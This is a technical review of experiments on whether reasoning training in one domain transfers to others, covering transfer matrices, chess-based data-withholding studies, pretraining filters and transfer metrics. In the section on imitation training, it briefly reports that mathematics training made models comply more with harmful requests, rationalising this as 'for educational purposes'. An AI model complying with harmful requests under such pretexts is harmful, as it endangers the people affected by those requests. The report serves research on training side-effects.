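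The individual scores support only part of this. Training on mathematics improved scores on most of the code tests, but training on code did not improve mathematics scores overall. Among the released models, those trained only on code had gained 15.4 points in mathematics, more than the 9.5 they gained in code. Much of the mathematics gain came from base models with implausibly low starting scores, including one that rose from 11.4% to 80.1% on GSM8K. The effect disappeared when the three copies shared a sensible starting point.

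The evidence about knowledge tasks is weaker still, because the copy trained on knowledge problems got worse at them too. Its rewards rose during training, so it learned to answer its training questions, but this improvement didn't carry over to the tests. If training on knowledge problems doesn't raise these scores, we can't infer much from the fact that training on mathematics doesn't either. Most of the decline also comes from one test of financial problems, FinBench. The LegalBench scores hardly moved, and all three copies improved on PubMedQA. It would be more accurate to say that all three kinds of training lowered FinBench scores than that mathematical reasoning doesn't transfer to knowledge tasks.

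Hu and colleagues then repeated the mathematics training with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained an average of 1.4 points outside mathematics, a statistically significant increase. Some individual scores changed much more. Its score on the medical test MedQA rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its score on the programming test MBPP fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Mathematics training is unlikely to have taught the model that much medicine. Its initial MedQA score was no better than guessing on a five-option test, so it probably learned to give readable answers.

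Their results also show why several seeds are necessary. Two versions of the mathematics copy, each trained for one pass through the same data, scored 87.1% and 72.6% on MATH-500. The difference may be due to chance, or they may have tested the two versions differently. The gap of 14.5 points is larger than any change from one domain to another in the main experiment.

### Six domains and 3,000 problems each

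Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a larger matrix in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Their Guru collection contains problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They drew 3,000 problems from each domain and used GRPO to train separate copies of two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B.

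Mathematics, code and science scores improved after training on almost any domain. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved much less unless the copy had trained on the domain being tested. The pattern was similar at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered mathematics, code and science heavily, so reinforcement learning on other material could bring out skills the model already had. They think the training had to teach new skills in the other three domains.

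Scores also rose more on easy tests than on hard ones. Training on other domains readily improved scores on MATH-500 and HumanEval, but the gains were considerably smaller on the 2024 AIME competition and LiveCodeBench, a test of harder programming problems. Scores barely changed on tests where the base model had scored close to zero. Some of the hardest tests were in logic and simulation, so the difference between the two groups of domains could partly be due to difficulty.

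Some details of the design make the matrix less exact than it looks. Cheng and colleagues tested the model on 13 tasks every 10 updates during each run and kept the version with the best average score. This favors versions that did well across domains, partly by luck. In their map of individual tests, they also scaled the colors in each column from its lowest score to its highest, so a column in which all copies scored between 70% and 72% would show as much contrast as one that ranged from 10% to 60%.

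They also trained a copy on all six sets together, and it did about as well as the specialist in each domain, or better. This copy was trained on 18,000 problems, 3,000 from each domain, while each specialist was trained only on the 3,000 from its own domain. The result is good evidence that the domains interfered little with one another, but weaker evidence that they helped one another.

Even within a domain, the choice of training problems can change how much transfers. Cheng and colleagues compared two copies of the 7B model, one trained on a mixture of easy and hard mathematics and the other mainly on hard mathematics. The copy trained mainly on hard problems scored higher on AIME (21.7%, compared with 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval (73.1%, compared with 82.3%). A claim that mathematics training transfers to code is therefore incomplete unless it describes the training problems.

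### Mathematics, code and puzzles

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) conflicts most clearly with the Guru results. The study also used Qwen2.5-7B, and trained both the base model and the instruct version, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Its puzzles included knights and knaves, in which the solver works out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. It also tested the models on zebra puzzles, which are similar to the rota puzzle but larger, and in which the solver fills in a grid of people and their attributes.

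The table shows accuracy for one training set from each domain. The copy trained on mathematics went through 10,000 problems 12 times, the one trained on code went through 12,000 problems 15 times, and the one trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles went through 5,400 puzzles 25 times, so the amounts of data and computation differed.

| Starting model and training | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights and knaves | Zebra |
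|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, untrained | 56.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 17.9% | 0.3% |
| Base, mathematics | 76.0% | 82.0% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 21.5% |
| Base, code | 50.8% | 80.5% | 67.4% | 13.9% | 31.2% |
| Base, knights and knaves | 68.4% | 60.4% | 51.8% | 94.3% | 30.7% |
| Instruct, untrained | 69.0% | 82.9% | 62.8% | 10.1% | 31.5% |
| Instruct, mathematics | 72.6% | 78.1% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 29.7% |
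| Instruct, code | 72.0% | 84.2% | 68.4% | 17.6% | 32.1% |
| Instruct, knights and knaves | 73.2% | 74.4% | 62.8% | 99.1% | 17.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics improves performance on puzzles, and vice versa. Their combined mathematics training raised the base model's average score on the puzzle tests by 13.4 points, and their combined puzzle training raised its average score on the mathematics tests by 7.0 points.

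The zebra scores are weaker evidence that training in other domains improves puzzle solving. The base model scored almost nothing before training, and all three kinds of training brought it to between 21% and 31%, with code helping as much as knights and knaves. The instruct model scored 31.5% without extra training, and training it on mathematics or code made hardly any difference. The base model could probably already solve some of these puzzles but didn't present the grid correctly. The knights-and-knaves scores are stronger evidence, since training on mathematics raised them by 9 points for the base model and 15 for the instruct model.

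This also helps to explain the conflict with Cheng and colleagues, who found that logic needs its own training. They tested several released models, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B with a focus on mathematics or science, on zebra puzzles. The models scored between 0.07% and 1%, even though the scoring gave partial credit. A solver who filled in a five-house grid at random would get about a fifth of the entries right, so a score near zero suggests that the models hardly ever produced a readable grid.

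To guard against this problem in their own training experiment, Cheng and colleagues continued each run until the scores leveled off and included a larger model that was better at following instructions. But a copy trained only on mathematics may never learn to lay out a grid, however long the training lasts.

The instruct model's results are a better guide to the transfer of reasoning because it had less to learn about presenting answers. Training on knights and knaves raised the instruct model's MATH-500 score by 4.2 points, compared with 12.0 for the base model. The same training cut the instruct model's score on zebra puzzles almost in half. Since practice on one kind of logic puzzle can lower performance on another, "puzzles" is too broad a category to treat as a single training domain.

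Li and colleagues also varied the chat template. Switching from the training template to Qwen's own raised the MBPP score of the base model trained on knights and knaves from 51.8% to 64.4% and lowered its zebra puzzle score from 30.7% to 0.6%. This removed the apparent harm on MBPP and the apparent benefit to zebra puzzles. The model's HumanEval score stayed well below the untrained model's 70.1% with both templates (60.4% and 63.8%), and its accuracy on knights and knaves stayed at 94%. A transfer matrix should include results for more than one template, or at least evidence that its main results hold when the template changes.

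### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The experiments so far used reinforcement learning on different domains. Huan and colleagues compared training methods, using only mathematics as the training domain. The table gives individual test scores for their three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, from the 2025 version of the paper.

| Test | Base model | Imitation, thinking on | Imitation, thinking off | Reinforcement learning |
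|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (healthcare) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 35.0% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 41.4% | 70.0% |

The copy that imitated long reasoning became almost as good at mathematics as the one trained by reinforcement learning, and its science score rose nearly as much. But it got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues also measured how far training had shifted the models' word probabilities, using KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed. On the instruction-following test, the divergence was 0.019 for reinforcement learning and 0.283 for imitation with thinking off.

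In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Huan and colleagues now attribute the transfer more specifically to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has produced itself. Reinforcement learning normally works this way, unlike training a model to imitate another model's solutions. They report that on-policy training transfers better even when the learning is supervised. This explanation is plausible because a model is already fairly likely to produce its own answers, so learning from them requires smaller changes.

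Small changes to a model explain well why it keeps its old abilities, but it is less obvious how they explain why it gains new ones. Reinforcement learning barely changed the instruction-following score, which is retention, but it added 11 points on LiveCodeBench, which is transfer. An average over many tests can mix the two, making a method that only preserves old abilities look as if it transfers a skill.

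Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that imitation training can transfer too if it lasts long enough. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate long solutions to 20,480 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, they found the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. Scores on several other tests fell early in training, then recovered, and were above the base model's after eight passes.

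| Imitation training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, final explanation only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Countdown, with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through 2,500 problems with one pass through 20,000, using 640 updates in both cases. Repeating the smaller set gave better results on LiveCodeBench (51.7% versus 45.4%) and GPQA-Diamond (59.9% versus 46.8%).

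The early fall in scores is probably not a loss of reasoning ability. The models' answers were longest when their scores were lowest, and Ren and colleagues found that the models kept returning to unproductive approaches. The models had learned to produce long reasoning before they could use it well. Someone who tested them only at this stage would conclude that mathematics training damages programming, the opposite of what they would conclude from testing only at the end. Testing at several points takes little compute compared with the training.

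The same mathematics training also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In their written reasoning, they sometimes justified this with phrases such as "for educational purposes". The effect was much larger when the training solutions included long reasoning. A safety researcher should therefore add a column for harmful requests to the matrix, even if every training problem is harmless.

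### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. HumanEval and MBPP both test the ability to write short Python functions, yet Li and colleagues' mathematics training raised the base model's score on HumanEval by 12 points and lowered it on MBPP by 26. Hu and colleagues' Llama copy also gained 4 points on HumanEval and lost 17 on MBPP. A study that used only one of these tests could have concluded either that mathematics training improves coding or that it harms it, depending on the test. Mathematical skill can't explain the difference, which probably comes from how the tests present the problems or how the graders read the answers.

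Even the same model's starting score can vary between studies. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 60.4% on MATH-500 when Huan and colleagues tested it and 77.8% when Ren and colleagues did. This makes it risky to compare gains from different papers. Comparing copies of the same model within one paper is much safer.

The starting model's earlier training matters too. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already learned to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, and it scored 84.2% on MATH-500 before Hu and colleagues began. It already wrote out and checked its steps, so it could not gain much from learning to do so. Qwen2.5-7B started at 56.4% in Li and colleagues' tests and had more room to improve in this way. The small transfer in Hu and colleagues' study is therefore compatible with the larger transfer in Li and colleagues' study.

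The effect of model size on transfer is harder to assess. Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models transfer better, but they compared released models, and in one family the larger and smaller models had different base models. Ren and colleagues ran the same training on different models and found that the stronger ones transferred clearly better. Mathematics training with long reasoning raised LiveCodeBench scores by 17.6 points for Qwen3-14B and by 1.9 for Qwen3-8B.

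Larger models are not always stronger, however. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than both Qwen models but started with much lower scores, and training on Countdown raised its AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Today's leading models are far stronger than any model in these experiments, so the results are limited evidence about them. If the trend continues, they may transfer more of what they learn to other domains, but they also start with many of the habits that the smaller models had to learn.

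### Drawing out knowledge or teaching a skill

When training on puzzles or code improves a model's performance in mathematics, the model may have learned a general skill, or it may only have become more reliable at using mathematics it already knew. Cheng and colleagues favor the second explanation for mathematics, code and science.

Cheng and colleagues' main evidence is that these three domains gained from almost any training. This fits the explanation, but they compared only six domains and inferred how much pretraining had covered each one instead of measuring it. The domains that gained less also had some very hard tests and more unusual answer formats. Either could produce the same pattern without any difference in prior knowledge.

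They also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (its pass@64). Suppose training raises the success rate to 80% on such problems but reduces it to zero on some others. The trained model will do much better with a single attempt, but the base model may overtake it when both get 64. Many researchers take this crossover as a sign that training made known solutions more likely without adding new ones.

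On AIME, the curves for Cheng and colleagues' final 7B model and its base model crossed at 64 attempts, while the curves for the 32B models never crossed. On zebra puzzles, both trained models solved problems that their base models did not. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training mostly drew out existing ability in mathematics but extended the models' abilities on the puzzles.

This evidence doesn't bear directly on transfer, because the final models had trained on all six domains, including mathematics and zebra puzzles. Learning how puzzle training improves mathematics would require the AIME curve of a copy trained only on puzzles. The curves also moved when Cheng and colleagues changed the settings that control randomness, and they recommend caution in treating pass@k as the limit of what a model can do. On zebra puzzles, a base model that never formats the grid correctly will also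 fail all 64 attempts, even if it can solve the puzzle.

Ren and colleagues' experiment with Countdown is more informative. In this game, the player combines a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The worked solutions contain no geometry, number theory or graduate-level physics, yet training a model to imitate them raised its AIME score by 27 points and its GPQA-Diamond score by 9. The model must have learned the mathematical and scientific facts in pretraining, so in that sense the Countdown training did draw out existing knowledge.

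Ren and colleagues believe that the model learned the reasoning procedure shown in the Countdown solutions, which were long and included attempts, checks and changes of approach. Imitating short explanations of 20,480 varied mathematics problems added only 2 points on AIME, although these problems were much closer to the test in subject matter than Countdown is. Their code training also supports this view, since a copy of the model that imitated long solutions to programming problems reached 60.3% on AIME, compared with 66.0% for the copy trained on mathematics.

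The two explanations are therefore compatible. A model can take its facts from pretraining and learn from another domain how to search for a solution and notice mistakes. It is still unclear whether the model learned to search during this training or could already do it and only started doing so more often. Qwen3-14B's large gain and InternLM's small one fit both possibilities, since a stronger model might learn the procedure more easily or might already have known more of it.

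An experimenter could narrow this down by training two more copies of the model, one on puzzles with random rewards and the other only to write long answers in the right format. If these copies improved as much at mathematics as one trained on puzzles with correct rewards, the content of the puzzles would not matter. Random rewards added 21 points on MATH-500 for a related Qwen model, more than the 12 that Li and colleagues' base model gained from knights and knaves, so those 12 points alone are poor evidence that puzzle logic carried over.

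The experimenter should also test the copies on a domain that pretraining can't have covered, such as problems with newly invented rules, and put all the necessary rules in the prompt. Training that only draws out knowledge of mathematics would not help with these problems. If the copy trained on puzzles beat both controls on them as well as on mathematics, and the gain remained when the template changed, a general skill would be the better explanation.

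## Withholding a skill's training data and measuring how fast it is learned later

When training on puzzles improves a model's mathematics, it is hard to know how much the model had already learned in pretraining. An experimenter who controls the pretraining can remove the examples that teach a skill, train a model on everything else, and measure how much of the skill it still learns. She then restores the examples and counts how many the model needs to learn the skill. If the removal was complete, whatever skill the model had before the examples were restored must have come from material about something else.

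Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, withheld training data for a grammatical construction but did not measure how fast models learned it later. They removed 2,448 sentences containing phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a collection of 100 million words, and repeated other sentences to keep the total the same. To pass a test item, a model had to assign the correct phrase a higher probability than each of four corrupted versions, which guessing would achieve 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full collection succeeded about 70% of the time, and those trained without such phrases succeeded 47% of the time. Removing related phrases, such as "a few days is all we need", lowered the models' accuracy.

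A filter can miss some examples, and *Under the Influence* (2026) raises the possibility that the missed examples explain results of this kind. Misra and Mahowald had tested for this by replacing 300 of the phrases with versions in a scrambled word order, to outweigh any they had missed, and their conclusions did not change.

### Reading the replies without learning to predict them

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, ran both halves of the experiment. In their chess experiments, the models learned from records of online games to predict the next move, as a language model predicts the next word. The skill was replying to check, an attack on the king that the player must answer by moving the king to safety, capturing the attacker or blocking the attack with another piece. The player to move is in check in about 7% of positions.

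The replies stayed in the records, so the models read them but were not trained to predict them. Marosi and Antal could also keep a fraction f of the replies as training examples. This method leaves the games intact, though a model may still learn something from the replies it reads.

A model that has trained for longer plays better in general, so the researchers compared models with the same background loss. This is the average prediction error on new games, excluding replies to check, measured in nats (lower is better). At 2.8 nats, a model typically gives the move actually played a probability of about 6%, and at 1.85 nats, about 16%.

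### Corpus support

To measure the skill, Marosi and Antal took the probability a model gives to legal replies and divided it by the total for legal replies and moves that leave the king in danger. If this share is q, the odds of a legal reply are q / (1 − q). They assumed that the odds rise in a straight line as the training includes more of the replies:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

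Here odds(1) belongs to a model trained on all the replies and odds(0) to a model trained on none, both at the same background loss. Corpus support, written τ, is what the rest of the training data contributes to the skill, in units of what the skill's own examples add. Its value comes from the same two models, because τ / (1 + τ) = odds(0) / odds(1). Dividing the first equation by odds(1) then gives

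odds(f) / odds(1) = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

At a background loss of 2.8 nats, τ was about 0.15, so for a model that keeps a tenth of the replies, the right-hand side is 0.25 / 1.15, or about 0.22. If full training would give q = 90% in some position (odds of 9), keeping a tenth of the replies would reduce the odds to about 1.96, making q 66%. If the rest of the data contributed nothing, the odds would be 0.9 and q would be 47%.

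The formula predicted the results of 15 small chess models with a typical error of 0.039 in the natural logarithm of the odds. Setting τ to zero raised the error to 0.92. The formula's errors were much larger for six other skills, including bracket matching and subject-verb agreement, ranging from 0.26 to 1.71. The formula therefore describes this chess skill well but does not hold for skills in general.

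Corpus support is also easy to misread because it can fall while both sets of models improve. It fell to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats because the odds of a legal reply rose about 1.5-fold in the models trained on no replies and fivefold in the fully trained models, which lowered the ratio between them. The drop does not by itself show that better models transfer less.

Much of the support came from closely related positions, so a large part of this transfer was near transfer by the usual distinction. A player who is not in check may still be unable to move a piece because doing so would expose the king. When Marosi and Antal also stopped training on positions with such a piece, corpus support fell by 63%. Removing a random 29% of all positions reduced it by 33%, and removing a random 16% reduced it by 19%.

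### Games without any check

To rule out learning from the replies that the models read, Marosi and Antal trained other models only on games without checks, then tested them at the first check of new games. The ranges below cover four model sizes.

| Measure | Trained on games without checks | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the move played first among the legal replies | 65–68% | 68–71% |
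| Preferred the legal move on both boards of a pair | 65–78% | 93–97% |
| Total probability given to legal moves | 45–52% | 85–91% |

The first row is the most striking, since picking a legal reply at random would match the player's move 29% of the time, and always picking the most common move would match it 40.5% of the time. But this measure includes only legal replies, so the model doesn't have to rule out illegal ones. A model could do well by knowing what good moves look like, without knowing that a check restricts which moves are legal. The last row shows that these models gave about half of their probability to illegal moves.

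The board pairs are better evidence about the rule itself. Each pair has two positions with the same two candidate moves, but the move that is legal in one position is illegal in the other. A model that ignored the board would prefer the same move both times and never get a pair right. The models trained without checks got most pairs right, so they had learned something about king safety from games in which no king was attacked. They were still far less reliable than the fully trained models.

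### What relearning costs

Marosi and Antal next took models trained without the replies, trained them on the replies, and measured how much data they needed to put 60% of their probability on legal moves when in check. They divided this by the amount that a new model of the same size needed. For the most advanced saved version from each training run, this ratio was between 0.10% and 0.78%. The 50 preparatory steps that restarted the training algorithm included none of the replies, but counting them raises the ratio to between 3.1% and 7.5%.

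A model already trained on chess should need little extra training to learn to reply to a check, because it has already learned how the pieces move, which a new model must learn first. The most advanced models with 9.7 million and 64 million parameters already gave legal moves 37% and 48% of the probability, so they had little left to learn. They might also have learned any new rule about chess positions quickly, whether or not they had learned anything about escaping from check.

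The scrambled-rule control separates these explanations. Marosi and Antal made a fixed table that swaps each possible move for another, and applied it to every move made in reply to check. The scrambled replies are as predictable as the real ones, and the amounts of data new models needed to learn the two rules were within 6% of each other. Experienced models started from the same saved versions for both rules, but needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled one. If they were only faster learners, they should have learned both rules equally fast.

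A follow-up experiment on a model with 9.7 million parameters shows how the gap grows. The figures below give the data needed to learn the true rule as a share of what a new model needs.

| Moves in training before the replies returned | Cost of the true rule | Cost of the scrambled rule |
|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 24% | about 38% |
| 145 million | 11% | about 27% |
| 619 million | 0.8% | about 10% |

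In the last row, the model learned even the scrambled rule with about a tenth of the data that a new model needs. That reduction doesn't come from knowing how to escape from check. The true rule took about a thirteenth as much data as the scrambled rule, and this further reduction depends on the answers being correct.

The model may not learn the true rule faster solely because it knows this particular skill. A scrambled reply is usually a move that no piece on the board can make, so knowing how pieces move also helps the model learn the true rule. The scrambled rule may be slow to learn partly because the model has to suppress its tendency to make sensible moves. A stricter control would use a false rule whose answers are ordinary chess moves, such as always moving the piece farthest from the king, provided that rule was as hard for new models to learn as the true one.

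### Practice on one kind of reply

If escaping from check were a single skill, practice on one kind of check should help with others. Marosi and Antal tested this with a model that had trained only on games without checks. They gave it 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks. Knights jump over other pieces, so a player can't block such a check and must move the king or capture the knight.

| Extra training | Probability of legal moves, knight checks | Probability of legal moves, only blocks legal |
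|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 39% |
| Replies to knight checks | 90% | 35% |
| Blocks | 55% | 89% |
| Ordinary moves | 62% | 35% |

The knight examples helped greatly with new knight checks, but in positions where the only legal reply was a block, they had the same effect as practice on ordinary moves. Practice on blocks did not help with knight checks either. This model therefore had to learn at least two separate things to follow what looks like one rule to a chess player.

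The result comes from one small model, with one run for each kind of practice and only 92 positions in the last column. Blocking is also never a correct reply in the knight examples, so "move the king or capture" fits them as well as the full rule does. More varied examples might have taught the broader rule. Still, the result is a reason not to treat fast relearning as evidence of a general skill, since the same model relearned each kind of reply quickly and separately.

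### Filtering medicine and programming

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They either discarded whole documents or hid individual words and phrases. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical tests. In other subjects they did about as well as an unfiltered model, except that the models filtered by words and phrases did slightly worse in biology.

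Hiding words and phrases left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Discarding documents left it no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, but larger filtered models also needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to catch up once they trained on medical text. Marosi and Antal argue that their chess results explain both trends, because corpus support and the training needed to relearn both fall as a model progresses.

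Rathi and Radford's result does not show that clinical reasoning is specific to medicine. A model can't deduce the name of a drug from texts about history, however well it reasons, and they acknowledge that their filter targets knowledge rather than capability. Giving the filtered model the relevant facts in the prompt would test its reasoning better. They also had no scrambled control, so the model could have recovered quickly because it retained some medical knowledge or because it learned faster in general.

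How fast a model learns a missing skill also depends on whether it ever had the skill. Chess models that had never learned to reply to check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn it as models that had learned it and then lost it through further training. Making a finished model unlearn a skill is therefore a different experiment from pretraining a model without it. Learning can also be slow for reasons unrelated to generality. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining as well as filtering the text. Their billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as one whose data had only been filtered.

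Marosi and Antal's experiment with the programming language Rust shows that how quickly a model appears to relearn a skill can depend on the measure used. They removed 97% of the Rust documents from the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters, then restored them. After 40 million tokens (words or word fragments) of ordinary training data, the model had closed three-quarters of its gap in predicting Rust terms. But after 63 million tokens, only 17% of the Rust programs it wrote would compile, about the same as before the data was restored. After 500 million tokens, 37% compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

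### From chess rules to reasoning

That delay is a reason to be cautious about applying these results to reasoning, which also requires many correct steps in a row. The chess tests concern a single move. Marosi and Antal's experiment with capital cities tests recall, and the model could learn which country a city belongs to from other sentences. Relearning the capitals quickly is therefore closer to benefiting from a semantic duplicate than to reasoning.

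Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, came closer to withholding reasoning itself. They pretrained small models on generated arithmetic problems set in two kinds of story. Problems in the first kind had up to 20 operations, while those in the second had only two, and the researchers varied how common the second kind was. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of every length in both kinds of story. The models failed to learn to solve problems in the second kind when it had made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, but when it had made up 1%, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

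The success suggests that long chains of reasoning can carry over to a setting where the model has seen only the basic steps. The failure is harder to interpret, because a model that has hardly ever seen the second story's vocabulary may never write a correct solution for reinforcement learning to reward, even if its arithmetic reasoning is fully general.

The data that replaces the withheld data also affects the result. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with the total amount of training data fixed, a model trained with code did worse on a set of mathematics tests than one trained without it. In *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), removing a collection of code made small models worse at predicting mathematical text. The two papers use different measures, but a model given more mathematics in place of code may improve simply because of the extra mathematics.

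The greatest practical difficulty is finding the examples to remove. A program can recognize a check in chess exactly, and medical or Rust text has a distinctive vocabulary, but people satisfy constraints in recipes, travel plans and detective stories without saying so. A clean experiment on reasoning is therefore easiest with small models and generated text. One model could train on rota puzzles and another on arithmetic problems instead, with seating plans withheld from both. The experimenter would then count how many seating plans each model needs to reach the same accuracy on them.

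The scrambled control is harder to design here than in chess. If the experimenter only swaps the guests' names in the answers, a model can solve the puzzle and then translate the result, so the control still uses the skill. A better control would keep the text but require a different procedure, such as treating each clue as an instruction to swap two guests. The experimenter would first check that this procedure is as hard for new models to learn as the original task. Suppose the model trained on rotas needs 500 seating plans and the other model needs 5,000, while both need about 5,000 examples of the control. The rotas would then have taught the model something that helps with satisfying constraints, and not just made it a faster learner.

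## Calculating transfer and its uncertainty

A training experiment produces a table of scores, which the experimenter has to turn into a measure of transfer. The choice between reasonable formulas can change which domain appears to have gained more, and sometimes whether anything appears to have transferred. Every result also has a margin of error, which depends on the number of problems, training runs and domains used.

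### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues devised an index to compare how well different models carry their gains in mathematics over to other subjects. For each test, they divide the change in score by the base model's score, which gives the relative gain. They average the relative gains within each group of tests and then divide one average by the other:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

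An index of 100 means the other tests improved as much as mathematics did, in relative terms. Huan and colleagues count anything above zero as positive transfer.

For example, reinforcement learning raised their model's AIME 2024 score from 13.0% to 55.7%, a relative gain of 328%. Its gains on the other three mathematics tests were 309%, 45% and 21%, so the average across all four was 176%. Outside mathematics, it gained 35% in science (GPQA-Diamond), 37% in programming (LiveCodeBench), 511% in planning (ACPBench) and 7% in healthcare (HeadQA), an average of 148%. The index is 148 as a percentage of 176, or about 84.

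The table compares the published indices with ones recalculated from the test scores in the 2025 version of the paper.

| Model | Average relative gain in mathematics | Published index | Recalculated index | Recalculated without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 176% | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| Imitation, thinking on | 157% | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| Imitation, thinking off | 18% | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |

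The published 68.6 is probably a copying error, because it is also that model's ACPBench score. Correcting it puts imitation with thinking slightly ahead of reinforcement learning, reversing the published order. But ACPBench has far too much influence on both figures, because dividing by the base model's implausibly low score of 10.7% makes the relative gain enormous. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning is clearly ahead.

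The index of 741.5 doesn't reflect unusually good transfer either. That model's average relative gain on the other reasoning tests was 134%, a little below the 148% from reinforcement learning. Its index is so high because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was only 18%.

A small gain in mathematics also exaggerates losses in the index. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as instruction following, the model that imitated solutions with thinking lost an average of 24.5 points, and the model that imitated solutions without thinking lost 16.6. Their indices on these tests are −41.2 and −250.2, so the second model appears to have done about six times worse even though it lost fewer points.

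The formula can't be used when a base model scores zero, because the relative gain is undefined. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored zero on both AIME tests, and the published index of 93.7 for its trained version matches the scores only if both tests are left out. The same calculation counts a rise from 0.4% to 0.6% on LiveCodeBench as a 50% gain, more than the larger model's rise from 29.7% to 40.6%. If training made a model worse at both mathematics and everything else, the index would still be positive, because the formula divides one loss by the other.

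Anyone who wants to use such an index should publish the two averages separately, along with the scores before and after training.

### Other ways to express a gain

Suppose training on rotas raises a model's score on seating plans from 60% to 75% and on timetables from 10% to 20%. A copy trained on all the domains, including these two, reaches 80% on seating plans and 50% on timetables. Seating plans gained more in percentage points (15 against 10) and as a share of the copy's gain (75% against 25%), but timetables gained more relative to the starting score (100% against 25%).

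| Measure | Seating plans | Timetables | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 15 | 10 | Seating plans |
| Relative gain | 25% | 100% | Timetables |
| Odds ratio | 2.00 | 2.25 | Timetables |
| Share of the gain from training on all domains | 75% | 25% | Seating plans |

The gain in points is the easiest to understand, but it treats a rise from 10% to 20% as equal to a rise from 85% to 95%, which may be much harder to achieve. Relative gain changes if we count wrong answers instead of right ones. Errors fell by 38% on seating plans (from 40% to 25%) and by only 11% on timetables (from 90% to 80%), so seating plans improved more by this measure, even though timetables had the larger relative gain in right answers.

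The odds ratio avoids this problem. On seating plans, the odds of a right answer rose from 1.5 to 3, so the odds ratio is 2. For wrong answers, the odds ratio is one half, which describes the same change. But odds ratios become very large when a score starts near zero or ends near 100%, and a few such values can dominate an average. Hu and colleagues report a mean odds ratio of 3.10 for their 18 released models in the domains they were trained on. Two models, at 22.47 and 15.58, account for most of the total. Averaging the logarithms, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out, and then converting back gives 1.40.

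The last row of the table takes account of how much room there was to improve. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used this measure for models that estimate the probability of a biological hypothesis from experimental results. They trained a model on two areas of biology, tested it on a third, and calculated

retention = (score without the third area − untrained score) / (score with all three areas − untrained score)

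Retention ranged from 70.0% for the effects of drugs on cancer cells to 26.3% for links between genes and human traits. These figures are based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis has support, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

Retention is easy to misread because the untrained model did worse than always answering 50%. On the gene-trait hypotheses, always answering 50% would have given a retention of 51% compared with the untrained model answering at once, or 37% compared with the version that reasons first. Both are higher than the trained model's 26.3%. A model can therefore score well above zero by learning to avoid badly wrong probabilities, without learning anything about which hypotheses are true. Igoe and colleagues separated these abilities and found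 that sensible probabilities carried over to the new area but the ability to rank hypotheses did not.

The ceiling can also be misleading if test results leak into the training data. In Igoe and colleagues' study, the training evidence for the model trained on all areas included the result being predicted for 53% of the gene-trait test hypotheses. Removing these hypotheses changed the scores little, but a larger leak would raise the ceiling and make transfer look smaller than it was.

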